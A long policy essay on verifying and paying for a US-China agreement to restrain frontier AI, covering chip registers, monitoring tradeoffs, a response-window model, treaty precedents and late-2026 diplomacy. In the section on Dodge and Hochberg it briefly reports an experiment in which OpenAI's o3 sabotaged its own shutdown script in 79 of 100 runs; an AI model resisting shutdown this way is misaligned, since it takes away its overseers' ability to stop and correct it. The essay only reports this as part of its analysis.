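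States have dealt before with the risk that inspections will expose commercial secrets. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker writes that Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure by IAEA inspectors. Other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to have their own commercial plants inspected too. According to the IAEA, nobody has substantiated a leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. But theft could be a greater risk with AI, because an inspector can't steal a reactor, while a stolen copy of an AI model could give a competitor much of the model's value.

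States can sometimes protect their secrets by agreeing to a broader ban that needs less intrusive monitoring. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers between the wars could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Spies might have been able to monitor such a ban without inspectors, but every economy would have lost the use of the vehicles. Their model leaves out this kind of economic loss.

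Parties to an AI agreement would also have to choose between giving up income and giving up secrecy. If they banned all very large data centres, satellites could do much of the monitoring and would expose few secrets, but the parties would lose a great deal of income. If they exempted commercial work, they would keep most of that income but have to accept closer inspection. The more a technology earns, the more reason the parties have to give up secrecy rather than income.

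### An agreement to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes an agreement that would preserve nearly all the income from AI, because developers could go on training and selling better models. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and let the other monitor it. Each government would gain some warning of what the other was doing.

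Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks such a bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A leader that expected a permanent lead would lose that advantage by giving warning, even though it would lose no income.

Inspectors would have to check that the declared runs were as described and that nobody was carrying out undeclared runs in known or hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the problem this way for any use of thousands of AI chips over several months. The main checks differ in how much information they expose.

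| Check | What it can show | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, from factory to data centre | How many advanced chips each side has, and where | How quickly a state could expand its computing, and where its supply is weak |
| Satellite images and electricity demand | Where the large data centres are | Little that a rival could not already find out |
| Power meters inside a data centre | Whether energy use fits the declared work | When developers run large experiments, and how reliable their equipment is |
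| Records of data passing between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | How a company organises its training |
| Logs produced by the chips themselves | In the most detail, what the chips ran | Models, data and code, if the logs are not secure |
| Re-running part of a declared job | Whether the job gives the declared result | The code and data for that part, if the checking computers are not secure |
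| Interviews and reports from whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Anything else they know |

### What inspectors could do now

The easiest task is counting new chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore consider it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a register with the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material.

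Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total, although it limited its search to large and visible sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

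Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as better algorithms force the threshold down, the search for hidden data centres will fail first, while monitoring of declared sites and new chips will still work. Starting the register early is therefore valuable, because inspectors will not have to search later for chips that were registered at the factory.

Inspectors can already learn a lot about declared sites, but much less about what the chips there are doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, and that re-running declared work leaves less room for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that flows into and out of a group of chips. The record would be raw evidence of how the owner had used those chips, but it would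 not help find undeclared ones.

Another approach is to make the chips unsuitable for the restricted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests dividing chips into small groups and restricting the flow of data between them, so that the groups could not train a large model together. If each group was big enough to run a finished model, its owner could go on earning income from existing products. A country could also keep its code private from inspectors while proving that it was not using those chips for a large training run.

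In 2023 Baker concluded, with qualifications, that preparation could make the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements no harder than those states had managed with nuclear weapons. Almost all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear power facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed those of their missile bases. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design. The preparation would include affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and a limited inspection system that states could expand later. IAEA inspections also started small, covering only research reactors.

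Two years later, Baker and colleagues set out six ways to verify compliance: features built into chips, monitoring of data traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The three technical methods would probably remain open to evasion until researchers made substantial progress, so the first of Baker's two preparations was in effect still unfinished.

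For that reason, states could more easily agree now to exchange chip registers and declare large training runs than to accept a strict limit that required inspectors to know what every chip was doing. *How to Catch a GPU* considers strict control of declared sites technically feasible, partly because inspectors could shut down any site they could not verify. But shutting down a commercial data centre would cost its owner all the income it earned. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better checks would let permitted work continue. They do not analyse commercial and legal obstacles.

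States could also limit AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including monitoring high-risk organisations. Inspectors who monitored research would learn more about companies' future products than inspectors who counted chips would.

### How better monitoring can increase fear of spying

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but according to Daley both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

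Daley fears that AI would make such disputes harder to settle. An AI system that can find a prohibited training run in electricity and chip records can also infer from them when a laboratory will finish its next model, or how fast a country could mobilise its computing. A more capable system may extract still more from the same records years later. A government that expects this will hand over less data. Its rival will then be less certain that the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement will use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections. Those demands will make the government more afraid of spying, so it will share even less.

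This argument is plausible, but Daley does not show that the cycle has occurred. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises the chance of detection at any given level of access, but it also increases the harm that the same access can do. Agreements become easier if the gain in detection outweighs the added harm. The missile sensor improved detection with almost no added harm, because it could be used to answer only one question. Large stores of raw data add more potential for harm, because nobody knows what a future system will find in them.

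Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. It would be especially useful for a profitable technology, because it could protect companies as well as armed forces.

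Daley would also have experts test claims that a country could evade the agreement, before politicians use those claims to block it. Panels that both sides trust could keep the methods secret but publish their conclusions and how uncertain those conclusions are. Finally, governments, companies and independent scientists should test monitoring systems together before negotiating positions harden. A group of scientists spent two decades doing similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would require much shorter cycles.

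He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. The panel would probably help least with a government that did not want an agreement, since that government could reject the panel as easily as it rejected the inspections.

### How long a government has to respond

Detecting a violation is of little use if the violator has already trained and copied its model. The response window is the time a state has to answer a breakout before the lead becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how this window changes during a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Gan models a stricter agreement than Daley's, because both countries stop improving their models, though they continue safety research.

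In Gan's main example, one country starts six months behind the other. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. Diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of its progress at first, but the follower has less to learn as it catches up. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would therefore take 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped, twice its original lag.

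Each country's computing capacity doubles every six months, even if both comply. A follower that waited a year before cheating would have four times as much and could catch up in 8.6 months. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' models would not have changed, but the leader would have less than half as much time to respond as it had at the start.

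### Two conditions for cooperation

Gan assigns each outcome a payoff that combines the value of survival, the value of strategic control, the risk of catastrophe and the cost of developing AI or pausing.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

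Without monitoring, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors discover a country's cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The probability that they catch it within *w* months is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they catch it, its rival restarts development and both countries race.

The first condition is deterrence. A country compares the certain 2.5 from complying with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. Complying is at least as good if

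*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

The second condition is that each country must be willing to participate. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and in the example monitoring reduces that gain by 27*m*. It will sign only if *m* is no more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires an *m* of about 0.032, which both countries would pay for. Inspectors would have a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A country that could not tolerate that risk would need more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

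The two conditions meet at a window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost more than either country gained from cooperating.

| Assumption | Last month in which the conditions for cooperation hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
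| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A government needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which raises the payoff from cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, the conditions hold until month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, the window is only 4.4 months from the start. An agreement between closely matched rivals could then begin only if monitoring were cheaper.

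The calibration is illustrative, and the months are not forecasts. Gan says he has no evidence to guide his values for survival and strategic control. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although the leader in his simulation would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When he uses the much higher risk of catastrophe from the scenario behind his timings, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader could not credibly threaten to restart.

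The shrinking window is a more reliable finding than any of these dates, because it follows from letting computing grow while the models stay the same. It is a serious problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

Gan's monitoring costs include resources but not lost secrets. In the main case of his example, each unit of monitoring costs 27, and an agreement can begin only if that cost is no more than 47. If countries lost more secrets as monitoring increased, losses worth about three-quarters of the inspection costs would be enough to stop the agreement from starting. Filtering secrets out of what inspectors see could therefore matter as much as making inspections cheaper.

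### Income during the pause and after a breakout

One part of Gan's model includes commercial use of AI. At full speed, a laboratory uses half its computing power to build more capable models and 5 per cent for safety, which leaves 45 per cent for serving customers. But the game between the two governments has no separate term for income from those customers.

This omission is harmless if a country earns the same amount from its existing models whether it complies, races or breaks out, because that income cancels out, as it did in the two-state game. The forgone return is then only the additional income that better models would have earned.

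Suppose each country that keeps developing AI earns an extra 0.1 in Gan's units, and both countries give this up when they pause. The shortest workable window then rises from 6.9 to 8.7 months, and cooperation ends within the first year. If the extra income is 0.25, the window must be longer than 12 months and the agreement cannot begin.

Income that a country would gain only from a successful breakout is less of an obstacle to agreement than income lost through the pause. If a country that broke out alone could capture a market worth 0.25, the payoff from a breakout would rise from 3.2 to 3.45 and cooperation would last until about month 11. The market would have to be worth about 0.72 to prevent an agreement, roughly three times the amount of income from continued development that would prevent one. Both kinds of income make cheating more tempting, but income lost through the pause also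 reduces what each country will pay for monitoring.

Companies can spend the income that a pause preserves on more chips. Gan treats the growth of computing as fixed, but acknowledges that a pause could change investment. The exemption for existing models makes the agreement affordable, but it would also shorten the response window if strong sales of those models kept that growth high.

The parties could limit purchases of new chips, which would reduce income, or make the inspections stricter as the pause went on. A rule that inspectors must detect a breakout within ten months would be adequate at the start of Gan's pause but too slow a year later, when a cheat would need less than nine months to catch up.

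## Building a grand bargain that pays for restraint

When an agreement would leave one state worse off and its rival better off, the rival can pay it to sign. In the two-state game, avoiding a race was worth 6 to each state in every period. Suppose state A would forgo a return of 7 by holding back and state B would forgo 3. A would lose 1 from the agreement and B would gain 3, so any payment between 1 and 3 from B to A would make both willing to sign. If A would instead forgo 9 and B would forgo 5, A would lose 3 and B would gain only 1, which isn't enough to compensate A.

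| Terms | A's gain from restraint | B's gain from restraint | Payment from B to A that satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They forgo 7 and 3 | −1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| They forgo 9 and 5 | −3 | 1 | None |
| The same, but each keeps a quarter of its return | −0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 to 2.25 |
| They forgo 9 and 5, and B makes a concession worth 4 to A that costs B 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | None needed |

A payment can work only if the two sides' forgone returns add up to less than 12, the total value of avoiding the race. A strategic lead changes who pays, but not this limit. In the earlier example of unequal rivals, avoiding the race was worth 4 to the leader and 8 to the laggard, which is still 12 in total. If each forgoes returns of 5, restraint leaves the leader worse off by 1 and the laggard better off by 3, so the laggard has to pay the leader between 1 and 3.

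The range of payments that keeps both states in the agreement is narrower than the range that gets them to sign. Assume, as before, a discount factor of 0.9 and inspectors who always catch cheating by the end of the period. Suppose also that B pays only after the inspectors report. In the first example, A would then cheat if it received less than 1.6, and B would cheat if it had to pay more than 2.4, so the range shrinks from 1–3 to 1.6–2.4.

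Once the forgone returns are too large for any payment to cover, negotiators can let the parties keep more of their income (third row) or bring in another dispute (fourth row). Bringing in another dispute helps only if a concession there benefits the state receiving it more than it hurts the state making it.

### Glaser's bargain over Taiwan

The argument that a grand bargain could slow an arms race relies on Glaser's *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (*International Security*, 2015). Glaser proposes that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would settle its disputes in the South China and East China Seas on fair terms and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia, including the alliances with Japan and South Korea.

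Glaser expects this bargain to ease military competition by removing much of the reason for it, even though the bargain limits no weapons. China imports much of its oil by sea, along routes that the American navy controls. It fears that the United States would cut those routes in a war over Taiwan, so it builds forces to contest them, and the United States sees those forces as a threat. Glaser doubts that any military measure could solve this problem, since two navies cannot control the same waters. Ending the American commitment to Taiwan would remove the most likely cause of a large war, and with it much of China's need to control the routes.

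China's concessions would mainly give the United States information about China's aims. The disputed islands are tiny, and Taiwan matters far more to China, so a Chinese government with limited aims should accept the exchange. A refusal would be a sign that China wanted more, perhaps to push American forces out of the region. For this reason Glaser prefers a bargain to ending the Taiwan commitment without concessions in return, although he considers the choice between them close.

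Glaser has serious doubts about his own proposal. It would endanger the democracy of Taiwan's 23 million people. China might conclude that the United States would give way elsewhere too, and Japan might lose confidence in American protection. The American navy would find it harder to detect Chinese submarines entering the Philippine Sea. He admits that the chance of reaching such a bargain may be low. He also sets aside American domestic politics and the process of reaching an agreement, during which a half-finished deal could be dangerous. Taiwan might declare independence while it still expected American help, just as China began to doubt that help would come.

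Glaser's bargain trades territory and alliances, not technology, so it is useful here mainly as an example of a concession that the receiver values more than the giver does. Glaser thinks China has greater interests in the region than America does, which means both could gain from the exchange, though not equally.

That difference in value has probably narrowed since 2015. Glaser weighs democracy, alliances and naval geography, but not chip factories. Now that one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the United States would also risk its supply of AI hardware by conceding Taiwan. The concession would be a poor way to secure restraint that has to continue year after year, because the United States could not take it back if China took control of the island and later resumed an AI race.

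### What two earlier treaties paid for

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members technology in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, describes how this exchange became part of the treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else.

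Starting in the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III now required that inspections not hamper economic development, and Article IV committed all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The United Nations General Assembly approved the revised treaty in June 1968.

Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some scholars doubt the treaty really exchanged assistance for signing. Swango, for example, argues that the United States had not firmly committed to providing assistance when the treaty was concluded, and that it also shared nuclear technology with states that stayed out. A state that can get assistance without signing has less reason to sign. After India's nuclear test in 1974 revealed the danger of sharing the technology with states outside the treaty, most major suppliers began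 to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements.

The benefits offered for restraint could also help a state to cheat. *The IAEA Solution* cites studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, though one also found that treaty members were less likely to start a programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu's later estimates also link membership to a lower likelihood of pursuing weapons. The assistance may therefore have made it easier for states to build a bomb while also giving them a reason not to.

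These states gave up a weapon that earned them no income and received help with a industry that earned money. An agreement to cap the most advanced AI models would have to make up for lost income, so the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a closer precedent. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers sold for use in refrigerators and aerosol cans and for cleaning electronics. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments phased it out.

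Substitutes kept the forgone return small. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could expect to sell their replacements. That year the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the United States about $21 billion up to 2075. The expected benefits, mostly from avoiding skin cancers, were so much larger that the country would have gained even by acting alone. In the two-state game, such a state restrains itself whatever its rival does.

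Other countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol, so its parties added incentives. Article 4 banned imports of the restricted chemicals from countries that stayed out, which made staying out less profitable. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. From 1990, a fund also paid their extra costs of switching to substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

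The Montreal Protocol had a major advantage over any AI agreement, because no country could overpower another by making more refrigerants. AI also has no equivalent of the replacement chemicals, which earned most of the same income with much less danger. A safer kind of AI that customers would pay for might help an agreement more than any fund.

The trade measures are easier to copy. American restrictions on chip exports already harm China, but a country could escape Article 4's restrictions by joining the treaty. To create the same incentive, the United States would have to promise to lift its restrictions if China complied with an agreement.

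### When a leader gains by sharing technology

If both states hold back, the one that loses less from the agreement compensates the other. In Stafford and Trager's model, only the laggard holds back, so the leader compensates it with technology.

In each period of the model, a state can spend money on research and may make a discovery. A discovery earns income immediately, and a state earns more from it if its rival doesn't have it. Any discovery might also be the one that makes AI transformative. The first state to reach that point gains in every later period, and the other loses. Research by either state can also cause an accident that harms both.

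Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends for good. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing income without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

The pact holds only if the gap between the leader and the laggard makes both prefer it. In the main numerical example, this happens when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good enough chance of winning. At three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself because it has so little to fear.

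This pattern appears when ordinary discoveries earn a moderate income. If they earn little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a pact. If they earn too much, the states race however large the gap between them. Both sides are also more tempted to break the pact when income is higher. This result is the clearest formal support for the claim that profit weakens a bargain.

Expected income from each new model can make a pact harder to reach, but fear of losing the whole race can make one easier to reach by giving the leader a reason to share. In the example, losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 4 in each later period. When Stafford and Trager lower this loss to 1, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader always refuses because it no longer fears defeat enough to share.

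Sharing technology can sometimes persuade a laggard to pause its research when cash would not. If the leader pays over time, it moves further ahead while the laggard rests, until the laggard can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and resume its research. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its word. In other cases in the model, only cash works.

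Negotiators could not take the right gap directly from the model, which counts discoveries, because nobody has a comparable unit for AI. A lead of six months might correspond to one important discovery or to five.

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) explains why a leader may refuse to share at all. In its model, the leader first decides whether to offer a dual-use technology. Each country then divides its resources between arms and consumer goods. Each keeps what it produced if they stay at peace, but if they come into conflict, they divide all the goods in proportion to their arms.

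Better technology lets the laggard produce more goods and more arms. A very unproductive laggard puts all its resources into arms, so a small improvement only makes it more dangerous. Once it is productive enough to make goods as well, further improvement also increases what the leader could win in a conflict.

If conflict is certain and the laggard can fully absorb the leader's technology, the model's equations imply that the leader gains by sharing when the laggard is already at least one-eighth as productive as the leader, and loses otherwise. If the transfer can raise the laggard only to half the leader's level, the threshold rises to about a quarter. Countries below the threshold are in what Camacho and colleagues call a "low-technology trap", in which the leader refuses to help them because they are weak.

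The evidence for this comes from patents that inventors filed abroad between 1995 and 2018, with sanctions as the sign of conflict. When sanctions were in force, doubling the technological distance was associated with about 6 per cent fewer patents from leaders to laggards. Doubling the laggard's own patents, a measure of its ability to absorb technology, was associated with about 17 per cent more. This support is modest because companies often file patents abroad to protect sales rather than to share their methods, and the data do not separate dual-use technologies from others.

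The model fits American policy on AI poorly. It predicts that a leader will deny technology mainly to countries far behind, but the United States limits what its closest rival can buy. This is most likely because the model has one period and no prize for coming first, so the laggard can never use what it learns to overtake the leader. In a version with strongly diminishing returns in civilian production, the leader can lose from helping even a close laggard.

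Camacho and colleagues also assume that the laggard promises nothing in return. Their leader refuses to share because it fears the laggard's arms, so an enforceable limit on those arms would make sharing more attractive. The pact in *The IAEA Solution* includes a promise of restraint, but that paper assumes the danger comes from research rather than arms. The United States would need China's promise to cover both research and arms.

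### When a richer state reopens the deal

A state that grows richer under an agreement may later demand better terms. In discussing his own bargain, Glaser considers the objection that China will have less to lose by breaking its promises as it grows stronger, so the United States might be unwise to rely on them. He replies that the danger depends on what China wants. If control of Taiwan would largely satisfy it, greater strength would give it no reason to break the agreement. The United States would also keep enough forces in the region to protect its allies.

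This reply is weaker when the dispute is about income. A government may have limited territorial aims, but few governments decide they have had enough economic growth. Suppose B pays A 2 to hold back, and the forgone returns then rise from 7 and 3 to 9 and 5. A now needs at least 3 and B can afford no more than 1, so the agreement fails even though neither government has become more aggressive.

The problem is serious for long pauses, such as the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting research group, proposes in Plan A. Gan's model already suggests that inspections might not sustain such a pause for its full length. Even if inspections were free and perfect, rising returns could end the pause early, as these invented numbers show.

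| Year of the pause | A forgoes | B forgoes | Joint gain from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | −3 |

Over the five years the pause is worth 5 to the two states together, so if both could bind themselves at the start, a total payment of between 5 and 10 from B to A would satisfy them. But in the last two years A would lose 5 and B would gain only 1, so B would stop paying and A would leave. Since both know this from the beginning, the agreement may fail in the earlier years too.

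B could solve part of the problem by depositing the later payments in advance with a third party, which would release them only while A complied. B would forfeit the deposit if it left the agreement first. Alternatively, the agreement could let both states keep more of their income each year, but this would weaken the pause.

Glaser suggests dividing a bargain into steps. For example, the United States might end arms sales to Taiwan while China stopped using force to advance its maritime claims. If China broke its word, the United States could return to its earlier policy. Such steps work best when a state can withdraw its concession quickly. A government can restore a tariff or stop issuing licences for chips within weeks, although chips already sold will keep working. It can cut off rented computing power at once.

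Even a small step can stall. In 2008 China and Japan agreed to share resources in the East China Sea and leave the question of sovereignty for later, but Glaser noted in 2015 that they had not yet carried out the agreement.

### What the United States and China are trading in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has offered to slow its development. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

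At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one follows Trump in calling the technology "super intelligence". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the governments had not decided which incidents would justify using the channel, what information they would share or when the channel would open.

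The AI terms were part of a wider package. The governments agreed to ease tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction and continued to work on American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths. China also promised to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

Before the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent hoped to exchange good practice in testing advanced models and to keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As reported, the understanding includes no way to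 verify compliance, and neither country would lose commercial income by following it.

This package of deals is not yet the kind of grand bargain the argument needs, because nobody has promised restraint or paid for it. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that both leaders have resisted calls to slow development. A payment between the two governments cannot help if each expects to gain more from racing than from restraint.

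The United States has also kept the most valuable thing it could offer, access to advanced chips, out of the talks. It restricts China's access to these chips but licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, called chips that need export licences the "crown jewels" of American technology and said the September talks had not covered them. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere. Keeping chips separate may well help the two sides agree on incident reports, but it also prevents them from exchanging chips for restraint.

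China is preparing export controls of its own. On 16 October it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. China could later offer to relax these controls, but this would be worth little to a country with better models of its own, and rare earths give China more to bargain with.

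What each side should offer depends on who holds back. If only China slowed down, the United States would have to pay. Chips would be the obvious payment, but they would increase the computing power that the agreement was meant to contain and shorten the time available to respond to a breakout. If both countries paused and the United States had more income to lose, China would have to pay. It could do so through purchases and tariffs, which would not directly speed up either country's AI.

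The concessions now under discussion are far too small for that. Even a cut of ten percentage points in the tariff on $30 billion of goods would save importers only $3 billion a year. The five largest American spenders on AI are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. Investment is not the same as forgone income, but the gap between the two figures gives some idea of how much more the two governments would have to offer.

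### Whether the United States should bargain at all

Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, July 2026) that the United States should deny China technology instead of trading it for promises. They say China would want a treaty because it would expect American firms to obey the law while its own firms ignored it, and because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone down.

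Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They add that inspectors cannot usefully count or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing these claims. They cite Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme as a warning about sharing, because some of its technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

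The United States and its allies control most of the chips and the equipment for making them. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on both, and on cloud services. They cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good enforcement could extend it to ten.

The argument about cheating is a good reason to distrust a treaty that pays in advance. It is less persuasive against a bargain in which each payment follows an inspection and stops after a violation. The objection that China would join only if it expected to benefit applies to any state that signs an agreement. For a bargain to work, compliance must be worth more to China than cheating, whatever its leaders intended when they signed.

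Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on keeping track of chips. By their own account, existing controls have serious gaps. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States could enforce the controls they want, it could also count much of the hardware an agreement would cover. This answers only part of their objection, because American officials can inspect exporters at home without China's permission but would need it to check chips in China, including those China makes itself.

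Dodge and Hochberg also leave the shared danger out of their conclusion. They report an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs, and they call it incredibly important to find some way to control the spread of such systems. Yet they recommend moving as quickly as possible. In the two-state game, that advice is sound if the danger is small or if the leader expects a large and lasting advantage. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the leader would gain such an advantage, but they do not show that it outweighs the danger.

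The best reply to them is therefore a limited exchange that the United States could stop. The United States might rent computing power to China for approved civilian work, one month at a time, if China declared its large training runs and let inspectors check them. If China refused access, the United States would stop the service, having lost little. China would agree only if it valued the computing power more than the secrecy it gave up, and its own chips will make American ones less valuable to it over time. If the estimates that Dodge and Hochberg cite are right, the United States could lose half of this bargaining power within five to ten years, even if it never uses it.

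## Giving an independent institution the power to inspect and decide

If the United States rented computing power to China and could stop the service after a refused inspection, someone would have to decide what counted as a refusal. China would not trust the American government, which might invent a violation to keep its chips at home. An independent institution could decide instead.

### What independence adds to inspection

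Independent inspectors can produce information that outsiders believe. In early 2003 the American government said that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March the director general of the IAEA told the United Nations Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme, and that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. He was right on both points, but the invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later.

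Independence can also protect secrets. International staff with a duty of confidentiality visit the plant, and the rival government receives only their conclusions. This protection depends on the staff being independent of national governments. The CIA penetrated the earlier inspection teams in Iraq partly because the teams borrowed experts and equipment from national governments.

A finding that neither rival controls is harder to abuse. In the two-state game, a finding of cheating ends the agreement. Suppose that findings are sometimes wrong, or that a government that wants to leave sometimes makes one up. Let *f* be the probability in each period that a false finding ends the agreement although both states are complying. At a discount factor of 0.9, the detection probability needed to deter cheating becomes

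(*e*/9 + 6*f*) / (6 − *e*).

| Return given up (*e*) | No false findings | False finding in 1 period in 20 | False finding in 1 period in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.86 | Unattainable |

A state has less reason to comply if the agreement may collapse anyway. Slightly better detection makes up for this when the state gives up little income by complying, but when it gives up a lot, false findings can make the agreement impossible to enforce. Impartial inspectors are therefore more valuable for a profitable technology than for a missile.

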